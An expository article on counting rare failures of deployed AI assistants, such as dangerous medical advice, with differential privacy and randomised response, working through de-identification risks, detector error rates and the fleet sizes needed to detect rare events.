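# Privacy-preserving collection of rare failure reports from deployed AI systems

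## What a failure report contains and what it can reveal

Privacy-preserving failure reporting lets the developer of an AI system count how often the system fails in ordinary use, while limiting what anyone, including the developer, can learn about the people affected. It is based on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy from 2006, and on survey techniques from the 1960s. Census offices already use such methods to publish population tables, and phone makers use them to learn which emoji people type. Serious failures are harder to count than emoji because they are rare, and the random noise that protects people obscures small counts more than large ones.

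Suppose an assistant runs on 10 million devices, each used by one person. In one week, it gives dangerous medical advice on 100 of them, such as telling someone to double a dose of blood thinner or sleep off chest pain. The base rate, meaning the true share of devices that have the failure in that period, is then 1 in 100,000. The developer has good reason to want this number, because the cause may be a single faulty update that engineers could withdraw within a day. If nobody notices, the same rate produces more than 5,000 cases in a year. The simplest way to measure the rate is to have every device send in its conversations, but that would show the developer the medical worries of millions of people in order to find 100 cases.

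### Failures, signals and incidents

A failure is the event itself, such as an assistant giving advice that would hurt someone who followed it, whether or not anybody notices. A failure signal is a recorded sign that a failure may have happened, such as an automatic flag, a complaint or a crash. An investigated incident is a case in which somebody has looked at the evidence and concluded that the system did fail, and preferably worked out why. These counts can differ widely. For a hundred failures, there might be twenty complaints and several thousand flags, of which the developer's staff might examine a few dozen.

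Even after an investigation, some doubt remains about whether an answer was a failure. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in serious mental-health conversations agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Counting the example's "100 failures" therefore requires a settled definition of dangerous advice, which a real developer would first have to write.

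The signals differ a good deal in what they tell the developer and what they give away.

| Failure signal | What it tells the developer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | A detector matched a conversation to a category that somebody defined in advance | This person probably had a conversation of that kind |
| User complaint | A person was unhappy, often with a reason in their own words | Whatever the person writes, and usually who they are if they want a reply |
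| Crash | Where in the code the software stopped, and in what state | Device model, software version and time, sometimes with scraps of text from memory |
| Full transcript | What the user asked and what the assistant answered | Everything the user typed, including facts about other people |

Crash reports are the easiest of these to act on, but they are nearly useless here because an assistant that recommends the wrong dose has not crashed. Complaints come from users who noticed something wrong, and a user who recognises advice as dangerous was never in much danger from it. Complaints therefore miss the users the developer most needs to hear about, those who believed what they read. An automatic flag does not depend on the user's judgement, but it carries almost no detail and covers only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

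The transcript is the part of a report that an investigator would actually want, and it is by far the most revealing. Not asking for a name does little to stop people from describing their own lives in it. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users got free access in exchange for agreeing to share them. It found deeply personal disclosures in what users typed, even though they did not have to create an account or enter personal details to get access.

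A cautious developer might therefore shrink the report to a single bit, with each device sending "yes" or "no" for whether its detector found dangerous medical advice that week. A "yes" still shows that the device's owner was asking about a medical matter, and if the category is narrow (wrong advice about HIV medication, say), it comes close to identifying the illness. An employer who manages the phone, an insurer, or the other side in a custody case could use that information. Having only the affected devices report is worse, because sending any message then amounts to a "yes", and the message arrives with a network address. A mistaken "yes" can harm the owner in the same way.

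### Why removing names is not enough

The usual remedy is to remove names and account numbers from the report. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) observes that many people believe this is enough. The main US law on medical privacy has rules based on the same assumption.

Records can identify people even after their names are removed. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched medical records without names to the public voter roll by gender, postcode and birth date, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. She later found that those three facts single out 87% of the US population, a result that the US standards agency NIST recounts in its December 2023 draft guidance on differential privacy. Other researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, and showed that four points of place and time identify 95% of the people in a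 set of mobile-phone records. A failure report that lists device model, app version, language, region and hour carries the same risk, because the combination may be unique to one person even if each field is harmless by itself.

Free text used to be somewhat protected because reading it took so much work, but language models can now do that work. In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews by an AI interviewer with working people about their use of AI. The script for most of the interviews promised participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a language model with web search could match scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers, and so identify the scientists. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with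 LLMs*, then ran a search agent on 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of those identifications correct, though they could not check with certainty. The agent cost between one and four dollars per profile.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 verified matches (3.4%). To measure defences, they also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people whose identities they knew. After they masked names, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts that their models had identified, at least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of them.

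That last figure comes from a sample of transcripts already shown to be identifiable, from people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, so it measures how poorly masking works more than how exposed an ordinary user is. The 3.4% is a better guide to a mixed population, but those transcripts were also about professional work, which leaves a public trail. A question about a rash can't be matched to a published paper. On the other hand, a medical conversation may well contain an age, a town, a rare diagnosis and the date of an operation, and the person trying to identify the speaker may be a relative. It is therefore unclear how far either rate applies to other kinds of conversation. If 3.4% did hold for the 100 failures in the example, three or four people would be identifiable from their stripped transcripts, and the developer would have no reliable way to tell beforehand which ones.

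### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the task of sorting identifying details from harmless ones. It limits how much any published result may depend on any one person, whatever the details are and whatever else an observer knows. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, give the standard form. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data, and let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

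Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ = 0, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

The factor also limits what an observer can conclude. Suppose an insurer has no reason to single out a customer and puts the chance that he was one of the 100 at 1 in 100,000. If the other customers' data carry no information about him, an output with ε = 1 can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 100,000. The maximum is about 1 in 675 with ε = 5 and 18% with ε = 10. An insurer with better information might start at 1 in 10, and that chance could rise to 23% even with ε = 1. The rarity of a failure therefore gives people some protection in itself, but only against observers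 who know little about them.

There is no agreed threshold for how small ε must be. NIST calls values up to 1 conservative. It notes that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, where protection depends heavily on the situation. Cummings and colleagues say that many large deployments ended up with settings that give little if any meaningful privacy.

If the allowance δ is larger than 1/n, a procedure can pick one person at random from n, publish that person's record in full, and still satisfy the definition. As Karmitsa and colleagues explain, in the worst case a procedure can fully expose δ times n people, so δ should be far below 1/n. With 10 million devices, that means far below one in ten million. A common choice for δ is 1 in 100,000. NIST considers this reasonable when analysts translate a guarantee from variants of differential privacy that rule out such total exposure.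 For a procedure that does not rule it out, the same δ on 10 million devices would permit 100 exposures, as many as there were failures.

An ε also means little without the privacy unit, which specifies whose data, and how much of it, the two datasets differ by. The unit can be one report, one person's data for a week, or all of a person's data. If the unit is one report, a person who sends thirty has a guarantee for each report but a much weaker one for the pattern they form. A weekly unit protects what someone asked this week, but it gives less protection to a patient with a chronic illness who asks about the same drug every week for a year. NIST recommends protecting all of a user's data as the safest default, and it regards the privacy unit as in many ways more important to real privacy than ε.

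The guarantee doesn't protect against two risks, however small ε is. First, if readers learn from the totals that the assistant gives bad advice about a certain drug, they can draw conclusions about anyone who takes that drug and uses the assistant, whether or not that person's data was included. Second, the guarantee covers only the output of M, so it doesn't protect against a thief who copies the raw answers from a server.

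### Local and central forms, and noise on a count

The definition does not settle who runs M. In central differential privacy a party that everyone trusts collects the true answers, computes the total and adds noise before anyone else sees it. In local differential privacy each device randomises its own answer before sending it, for instance by randomised response, in which the device sends the true answer only with a known probability. The collector never receives the true answer, and the requirement now applies to each message: for any two true answers x and x′, and any message y,

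Pr[device sends y, given x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[device sends y, given x′]

A device must therefore send almost the same mixture of messages whether or not the assistant failed on it. This removes the need to trust the collector. Karmitsa and colleagues recall a software fault in 2018 that exposed the data of 52.5 million Google+ users. However, each of the 10 million devices must add noise, whereas the central form adds noise once.

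For a count, the basic tool of the central form is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one person changes the number of devices that answered "yes" by at most 1, a bound that specialists call the sensitivity of the count. The mechanism publishes the true count plus a random number Y from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero whose density at u is

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|u|)

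If the count is 100 with a certain person included and 99 without them, the probability density at any published value z depends on its distance from 100 in the first case and from 99 in the second. Those distances differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires when δ = 0.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, and its magnitude is below about 3/ε 95% of the time. At ε = 1, a true count of 100 is therefore published as a number between 97 and 103 in 19 weeks out of 20. At ε = 0.1 the range is 70 to 130, which is still clearly above zero. The noise does not grow with the number of devices. In a week with no failures, the published count is negative half the time. Replacing negative counts with zero makes the published numbers too high on average, but it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and neither does any other calculation the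 developer performs on the published count.

The mechanism does not reveal which devices failed. Cummings and colleagues list outlier detection among the analyses that are incompatible with differential privacy. The two are incompatible because differential privacy, by definition, hides whether any particular person's record is present. A total can therefore show a hundred failures, but not a single catastrophic one, at any ε small enough to give meaningful privacy.

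### Detectors make mistakes before any noise

All this took for granted that each device holds the right answer. In practice the answer comes from a detector, probably a small model that reads the conversation and looks for dangerous medical advice. Give it a sensitivity of 90%, in the medical sense that it flags 90% of the devices where the assistant really failed, and a specificity of 99.9%, so that it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Few people would call that a bad detector. In the week of the example it produces

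- true flags: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- false flags: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

In the example, fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real failure. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its own detection of unsafe conversations, and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which is ten times as common as the failure in the example. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

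A developer who cannot tell which flags are real also cannot reliably detect failures from a rise in the weekly total above its usual 10,000, because the number of false flags varies by chance. If false flags occur independently, their weekly number has a standard deviation of √(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 100, which is more than the 90 true flags. A week without a single failure would reach 10,090 flags nearly one time in five. Laplace noise at ε = 1 adds a standard deviation of only 1.4, so removing the privacy protection would not noticeably improve detection.

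Watching the total for longer would help somewhat, since the surplus would reach three standard deviations after about twelve weeks if the failure continued at the same rate. But this assumes that the false-flag rate stays fixed, which looks like the weakest part of the case for watching only the total. A fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.899% adds 100 false flags a week, more than the entire signal. A news story that prompts people to ask the assistant about one medicine could easily cause that, and so could a change in the assistant's answering style.

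The 90 true flags would stand three standard deviations above chance in a single week only if there were no more than about 900 false flags, which requires a specificity of 99.991%. Even then, only one flag in eleven would be real. These rates are per device per week, but a detector usually judges one conversation at a time. Among users with 50 conversations a week, a detector with 99.9% specificity per conversation would wrongly flag nearly 5% every week.

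Published figures give some idea of how rare the events a developer wants to count may be. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It estimated that 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In the example of 10 million devices, the same percentages would give 7,000 and 15,000 people, or 70 and 150 times the number of failures. Even at that frequency, OpenAI says such conversations are difficult to detect and measure, and warns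 that its estimates may change materially.

These percentages describe the state users were in, whereas a failure count would measure how often ChatGPT answered such users badly. The same document reports that the GPT-5 model of the time met OpenAI's standard in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were hard, and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 8% failure rate cannot be applied to 7,000 people to predict 560 failures a week on 10 million devices. For real traffic, OpenAI gives only an estimated 65% drop in answers that fell short in difficult mental-health conversations, with no absolute rate to compare with the 1 in 100,000 of the example.

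## How randomised response protects one answer and still yields a count

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys that ask embarrassing questions, which some people refuse to answer and others answer falsely. He doubted that more persuasive interviewers could do much about this. People are reluctant to confide in a stranger who writes the answer down next to their name and address, so he designed a method that asks them to reveal less.

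Suppose that everyone belongs either to group A, which people dislike admitting to, or to group B. The interviewer hands over a spinner that stops at "A" with a known probability p and at "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" may come from a member of A whose spinner stopped at A, or from a member of B whose spinner stopped at B, and the interviewer cannot tell which. If π is the share of people in group A, the probability of a "yes" is

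πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The interviewer knows p and can observe the share of "yes" answers, so they can solve for π. This works for any p except 1/2, where the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/2 whatever π is, so π cannot be estimated. A simpler procedure suits software better. The respondent makes a true statement about their group with probability p and a false one otherwise, which Warner pointed out is mathematically equivalent.

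The method requires a larger sample. With p = 0.75 and a true share of one half, Warner calculated that 400 respondents would give the same precision as 100 truthful answers to a direct question. But people often lie when asked directly, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias, whereas it does average out the noise from the spinners. If 60% of 1,000 people are in group A and one in ten of that group denies it, direct questioning gives an estimate of 54% on average. By Warner's calculation, the spinner method with p = 0.7 has a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) only 40% as large, provided that it leads everyone to cooperate.

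That comparison assumes the trait is common. If 100 people in 10 million have the trait and ten of them lie, direct questioning undercounts by 10, while the noise from 10 million spinners would typically put the randomised estimate off by thousands.

### One bit from each device

Warner's method is useful on a device because the developer cannot leak, sell or hand to a court an answer it never received. Embarrassment, which the method helps human respondents overcome, does not apply to software. The method satisfies local differential privacy, as *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) recounts. We assume for now that the detector on each device is always right, so the deliberate noise is the only source of error. Each week, the collection works as follows.

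1. The device works out its true answer, which is "yes" if the assistant gave dangerous medical advice that week and "no" if it did not.
2. It sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Otherwise it sends the opposite answer, which happens with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε).
3. The collector counts the "yes" answers from all n devices. Call this number Y.
4. The collector corrects Y for the known error rate and so obtains an estimate of the number of failures.

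The value of p follows from the definition of local differential privacy. A device sends "yes" with probability p if it has had a failure and q if it has not, and p/q equals e^ε, the largest ratio the definition allows. For "no", the two probabilities are swapped. A larger p would exceed the limit, and a smaller p would add unnecessary noise. At ε = 1, a device sends the true answer 73.1% of the time.

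Randomised response can also use coin tosses. The device tells the truth if the first toss lands heads. If it lands tails, the device tosses again and reports "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. It therefore sends the true answer three times in four on average, as in Warner's example with p = 0.75, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Every device sends a message every week, so sending one reveals nothing. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) observes that the protection holds even when the collector can attribute an answer to a particular person, so a network address attached to the message does not weaken it. The same paper mentions that Google's Chrome browser used RAPPOR, a tool built on this approach, to detect security problems. Warner's respondents randomised their own answers with a spinner, whereas on a phone the developer's code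 does it, and somebody outside the company needs to be able to check that it really does.

### The estimate and its error

Let t be the true number of devices with a failure. The expected number of "yes" answers is

tp + (n − t)q = nq + t(p − q)

The term nq is the number of "yes" answers that would arrive if nothing had gone wrong anywhere. Each failure adds p − q to it. Putting the observed count Y in place of the expected one and solving for t gives the estimator

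t̂ = (Y − nq)/(p − q)

The estimate is unbiased because its average over the devices' random choices is exactly t, the number of devices with a failure. It can also be written as a sum of weights, one for each device's answer. *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* (2022) gives each "yes" a weight of e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and each "no" a weight of −1/(e^ε − 1), which at ε = 1 are 1.58 and −0.58. The weight averages 1 for a device with a failure and 0 for a device without one, so the sum over all devices averages t.

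The standard deviation takes only a little more work. Whatever the true answer is, each message is a random choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and q, and its variance is pq. The devices choose independently, so Y has variance npq. Dividing by p − q turns this into a variance of npq/(p − q)² for the estimate, the formula in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025). Now pq = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)² and p − q = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The factors 1 + e^ε cancel, and the square root is

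standard deviation of t̂ = √n · e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1)

The noise does not depend on the number of failures t. It is just as large in a week with no failures as in a week with a million, because each device contributes the same amount of noise whether or not it has a failure to report. Warner's variance has an additional term for the random choice of whom to interview, but this term hardly matters when the base rate is near zero. If the 10 million devices were a random sample from a larger fleet, it would contribute a standard deviation of 10 devices.

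Suppose ε = 1 and 100 of 10 million devices have had a failure. Of the 9,999,900 devices without a failure, 26.9%, or about 2.69 million, send a false "yes". Of the 100 devices with a failure, about 73 send "yes". About 27 of those 100 would have sent "yes" even without a failure, so the failures raise the expected total by only 46, from 2,689,414 to 2,689,460. Dividing 46 by p − q, which is 0.462, gives back the 100 failures.

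However, the total varies around its expected value by more than that. Its standard deviation is about 1,400, and dividing by 0.462 increases this to about 3,030 for the estimate. With 100 actual failures, the estimate would therefore fall between about −5,800 and 6,000 in 19 weeks out of 20. If the collector compared this week's estimate with one from a week with no failures, this week's would be higher about 51% of the time.

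Warner noted that his estimate could fall outside the range of 0 to 1, but considered this very unlikely in large samples. He was estimating proportions near one half. For a failure as rare as this one, the estimate falls below zero in 49% of weeks, even with 10 million respondents.

*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) proves that Warner's method is optimal for estimating a yes/no share at every ε, because any other one-bit design with the same guarantee is equivalent to Warner's with extra scrambling. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which applies randomised response to watermarks in AI-written text, also notes that this choice of p gives the smallest variance. For a fixed number of devices, a more accurate estimate from one-bit reports therefore requires a weaker privacy guarantee.

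### When a "no" is always true

One popular form of randomised response has a weaker privacy guarantee because a "no" reveals that the device had no failure. Each device tosses a coin and answers "yes" on tails or truthfully on heads. Every device with a failure therefore sends "yes", as do about half of the others. The collector doubles the number of "no" answers to estimate how many devices had no failure.

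*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) attributes this "forced yes" to a variant that Mangat proposed in *An Improved Randomized Response Strategy* (1994). Mangat describes it as people with the sensitive trait saying "yes" and only the others using Warner's spinner, but the probabilities have the same structure. A "yes" is still ambiguous, but a "no" can come only from someone without the trait, so it proves that nothing happened.

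That proof is enough to break local differential privacy. A device without a failure sends "no" with probability 1/2, and a device with a failure never sends it, so the definition would require

1/2 ≤ e^ε · 0

*Asymmetric Differential Privacy* (Takagi, Kato and colleagues, 2021) shows that no mechanism with a finite ε can give an answer that is certain to be right.

The design still gives a guarantee in one direction. For every message y,

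Pr[device sends y, given a failure] ≤ e^ε · Pr[device sends y, given no failure]

For "yes" the two probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so the inequality holds with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. For "no" the left side is zero, so the inequality always holds. No message can therefore do more than double the odds that the assistant failed on this device. For a person who did receive dangerous advice, this is the same limit on suspicion as under Warner's method with ε = 0.69. Unlike Warner's method, this design does not limit how firmly a message can rule out a failure.

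In *One-sided Differential Privacy*, Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017) made this into a general definition and explained why unaffected devices must sometimes hide the truth too. If a building tracks everyone's location except in the smokers' lounge, Bob's missing location reveals that he is there. They call this an exclusion attack. To prevent it, their algorithm releases each harmless record only with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1, so a missing record no longer proves that Bob is in the lounge. A forced "yes" from an unaffected device serves the same purpose.

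Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy*, prove that if "no" is not sensitive, the best possible design is Mangat's with unaffected devices sending a false "yes" with probability e^(−ε). When the base rate is near zero, the standard deviation of the estimate becomes √(n/(e^ε − 1)). In the example at ε = 1, that is about 2,410 devices instead of 3,030, which is a fifth lower but still 24 times the number of failures. Mangat's own comparison favours his design more because he held p equal rather than ε. At p = 3/4, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a failure by 3 in Warner's method and by 4 in Mangat's, so some of the extra accuracy comes from weaker protection.

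Mangat assumed that lacking the trait carries no stigma, and for most users of the assistant, a "no" in a failure report does seem harmless. An observer who already thought it 99.999% likely that nothing had happened becomes certain of it. But if a user seeks compensation for dangerous advice, a court might start from even odds, and a "no" in the developer's files would count heavily against the claim. It would also be weaker evidence than it looked, because real detectors make mistakes. If a detector missed one failure in ten, some injured users' devices would send "no".

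Takagi and colleagues accept the one-sided guarantee for a single yes/no fact whose "no" is not sensitive, but warn that asking about many such facts in turn leaks information again. If a device answered separately for twenty kinds of failure, its answers would reveal for certain each week that about half of them had not occurred.

Doudalis and colleagues add the condition that the observer knows of no correlations between records, which a faulty update could easily violate. Suppose ten phones in one office share a configuration, so that the assistant failed on all of them or on none. With a fair coin, ten "yes" answers multiply the odds of failure by 1,024, and a single "no" shows that the assistant failed on none of the phones. An observer can also combine answers under Warner's method, although no single answer is conclusive there.

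### What a "yes" reveals when failures are rare

A developer who keeps Warner's method can reduce the noise by raising ε. At ε = 9.1 the standard deviation is 33 devices, small enough for 100 failures to stand out. Takagi and colleagues call values above 8.4 abnormal, because ε is an exponent. At ε = 9.1 a device gives a false answer only about once in 9,000 reports, which seems to offer little privacy.

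The argument for such a setting is that rarity protects an answer from strangers, who know only how common the failure is. If ten million devices each lie once in 9,000 reports, they produce about 1,117 false "yes" answers and 100 true ones, so a "yes" is true only about 8% of the time. The observer's odds give the same figure. A "yes" in Warner's method multiplies those odds by exactly e^ε, the largest factor that Acharya and colleagues prove possible for a local report. At ε = 9.1 the factor is about 9,000, which raises odds of 1 in 100,000 to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%.

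Whether 9,000 is tolerable depends on what the observer believed beforehand. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) quote some critics of differential privacy who argue that people may not mind a large relative increase in risk if the absolute risk stays low, but care a great deal about even small increases when the risk is already high.

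| Observer's chance of a failure before the report | After "yes" at ε = 1 | After "yes" at ε = 5 | After "yes" at ε = 9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0027% | 0.15% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Kazan and colleagues show that an observer's estimated probability can rise most, in absolute terms, when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). They consider someone guessing whether a person's record is in a dataset, but the arithmetic is the same for a yes/no report. At ε = 9.1, the starting probability is about 1%, and a "yes" raises it to about 99%.

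An observer who starts at 1% is easy to find. Suppose the fault concerns one blood thinner, 10,000 users asked about it that week, and all 100 failures happened to them. A spouse, pharmacist or insurer who knows that a particular person asked about the drug already puts the chance that the person had a failure at 1 in 100. For that observer, a "yes" is close to proof. The people most likely to misuse a failure report usually know something like this.

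Even the 8% offers less protection than it seems to. A thief who stole the week's reports at ε = 9.1 would have a list of about 1,200 devices that reported "yes", almost certainly including all 100 that had the failure. A determined lawyer or journalist could contact the users of every device on the list. The other 1,100 devices would be suspected of a failure they didn't have. At ε = 1, the list would contain 2.69 million devices and omit about 27 of the 100.

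Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest that the data holder first decide how much a release may raise an observer's odds, then derive ε from that limit. In their illustration, the data holder accepts at most a doubling when the observer sees no connection between being in the data and having the trait, and never accepts more than a tenfold rise. For randomised response, a doubling corresponds to ε = 0.69 and a tenfold rise to ε = 2.3. These limits are only an example, and a developer could defend looser ones for a failure that is both rare and hard to guess, but it would take a very unusual argument to justify a 9,000-fold rise.

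Because failures are rare, a developer using ε = 9.1 could fairly say that a stranger who had only the stolen list would be wrong about eleven names in twelve. That does not justify calling the reports strongly private, because the guarantee ε describes is meant to hold against observers with any amount of outside knowledge. The developer also cannot control how rare failures are, which is what the reports are supposed to measure. If a bad update made the assistant fail on 1% of devices instead of 1 in 100,000, about 100,000 people would be affected, and each "yes" would be 99% reliable even to a stranger.

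## The rarest failure that noisy reports can reveal

A small ε makes estimates noisy, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when an estimate is too high to be noise alone. The rule here is to raise an alarm when the estimate is more than three standard deviations above zero. In a week without failures, this happens with a probability of 0.135%, so weekly collection produces a false alarm about once in 14 years. A threshold of two standard deviations would produce roughly one false alarm a year, which is tolerable for a single kind of failure. But a developer who monitored a hundred kinds would get about two a week, and engineers soon ignore alarms that are false that often.

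With randomised response on n devices, the threshold is three times the standard deviation worked out earlier:

3 · √n · e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1)

For the 10 million devices of the example, this gives the following detection limits.

| ε | Standard deviation of the estimate | Smallest count that reaches the alarm threshold | The same count as a rate | Count that sets off the alarm nine weeks in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
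| 0.5 | 6,260 | 18,800 | 1 in 530 | 26,800 |
| 1 | 3,030 | 9,100 | 1 in 1,100 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 4,040 | 1 in 2,500 | 5,760 |
| 4 | 436 | 1,310 | 1 in 7,600 | 1,870 |
| 8 | 58 | 174 | 1 in 57,500 | 248 |

When a failure's true count is exactly at the threshold, the alarm misses it half the time, because the noise pushes the estimate down as often as up. To set off the alarm in nine weeks out of ten, the true count must be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, as the last column shows.

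The example's 100 failures are below the threshold in every row. At ε = 1, they raise the chance of an alarm from 0.135% to 0.150%, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that the assistant had failed. At ε = 8, the chance of an alarm is about 10%, but a "yes" from a device multiplies the odds that a failure occurred on it by nearly 3,000.

A week with no apparent failures is hardly more informative. If 5,000 devices had failed, an estimate at ε = 1 would still be zero or below about one week in twenty. Cummings and colleagues warn that private results can omit outcomes whose counts fall below a threshold, and they want everyone with a stake in the results to help decide how much noise is acceptable. For failure reports, this means agreeing beforehand how many people the assistant may endanger in a week without detection.

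All these limits assume a detector that never errs. The detector described earlier, with a specificity of 99.9%, produces about 10,000 false flags a week, which is more than the 9,100 needed to reach the threshold at ε = 1. The alarm would go off in about six weeks out of ten even if the assistant never failed. The developer would have to measure the threshold from the usual weekly level instead of from zero, and assume that level stays constant.

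### The number of devices needed

More devices would help, but slowly. A failure with rate r affects rn devices, so the signal grows in proportion to n while the noise grows only with its square root. Setting rn equal to the threshold and solving for n gives

n = 9 · e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² · r²)

The formula divides by the square of the rate, so a failure ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many devices. At ε = 1 and a rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 83 billion devices, or about ten for every person alive. In a fleet of that size, the assistant would be giving dangerous advice on about 830,000 devices a week by the time the count reached the threshold. Weaker privacy reduces the required fleet to 1.7 billion devices at ε = 4 and 30 million at ε = 8.

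Collecting reports for longer is no better. If the developer added up the weekly estimates from 10 million devices, ignoring the effect on the privacy budget, the total would reach three standard deviations after about 8,300 weeks, or 160 years.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), which describes Google's tool for local collection, applies this law. It calculates that at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), it takes a million reports to detect something that 1% of users have, 100 million for 0.1%, and 10 billion for 0.01%. By the same law, 1 in 100,000 would take a trillion. These numbers are about 15 times as high as the formula above gives for the same ε, for two reasons. A RAPPOR report covers many possible answers instead of one yes/no question, which makes it noisier. The calculation also allows for testing many candidates at once, which requires a threshold of about five standard deviations.

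Without privacy protection, detecting a failure takes far fewer devices. If a failure affects 1 in 100,000 devices, a random sample of 230,000 that answer truthfully has a 90% chance of including at least one with the failure, and one true "yes" proves that the failure exists. The number needed grows with 1/r, instead of 1/r² under local privacy. Local privacy therefore multiplies the required sample by a factor that grows as failures become rarer. At this rate with ε = 1, the factor is already in the hundreds of thousands.

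### Whether a better local method exists

The optimality proof mentioned earlier shows that Warner's method can't be improved for rare traits by making false "yes" reports less frequent, even though he designed it for common traits. At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the unaffected devices send a false "yes", and the unaffected devices cause practically all the noise.

Suppose that a device sends "yes" with probability a if it has had a failure and b if it has not. With rare failures, the variance of the number of "yes" answers is close to nb(1 − b), and each failure adds a − b to the expected number. The developer therefore wants (a − b)²/(b(1 − b)) to be as large as possible. Local differential privacy sets one limit for each message:

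a ≤ e^ε · b for "yes", and 1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) for "no"

The limit for "yes" means that a − b is at most (e^ε − 1)b, and the limit for "no" means that it is at most (1 − e^(−ε))(1 − b). The quantity to be maximised can then exceed neither

(e^ε − 1)² · b/(1 − b) nor (1 − e^(−ε))² · (1 − b)/b

The first expression rises with b and the second falls, so the best b is where they are equal, at 1/(1 + e^ε), which is Warner's symmetric design again. Lowering the false "yes" rate further does not help, because the limit for "yes" then also lowers how often a device with a failure can send "yes". If the developer halved the false "yes" rate at ε = 1 from 26.9% to 13.4%, a device with a failure could send "yes" at most 36.6% of the time, and the detection limit would rise from 9,100 to 14,000.

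That argument covers only one-bit messages, but a device could send longer ones. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) proves that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, the best local method never needs more distinct messages than there are possible true answers, so one bit is enough for a yes/no question.

In *Sort, Partition, Randomize*, Ghazi, Nasser and colleagues (2026) consider a collector who must decide which of two known distributions the devices' true answers come from, such as "no failures" or "failures at rate r". They establish the form of the best method for this task at every ε. The method sorts the possible answers by how strongly each favours one distribution over the other, groups neighbouring answers into blocks, and has each device use randomised response to report which block its answer is in. When the only possible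 answers are "yes" and "no", the only useful grouping puts each in its own block, which gives Warner's method.

The theorem holds for a family of measures of how well the collector can tell the distributions apart, including those that count a false alarm as worse than a miss. Ghazi and colleagues mention rare-event detection as a case where one error is often worse than the other. A developer who is especially worried about missing a failure should therefore lower the alarm threshold rather than change the probabilities on the device.

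The grouping matters more when the device holds more than a yes or no. Suppose the detector scores each week from 1 to 10 for how likely it is that the assistant gave dangerous advice. When ε is small, the best method is to reduce that score to "high" or "low" and randomise the result. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for strong privacy with another measure of distinguishability. But the reduction discards information. When ε is large enough for that loss to matter more than the noise, randomising the full score works better, though ε is then already too large to protect anyone well.

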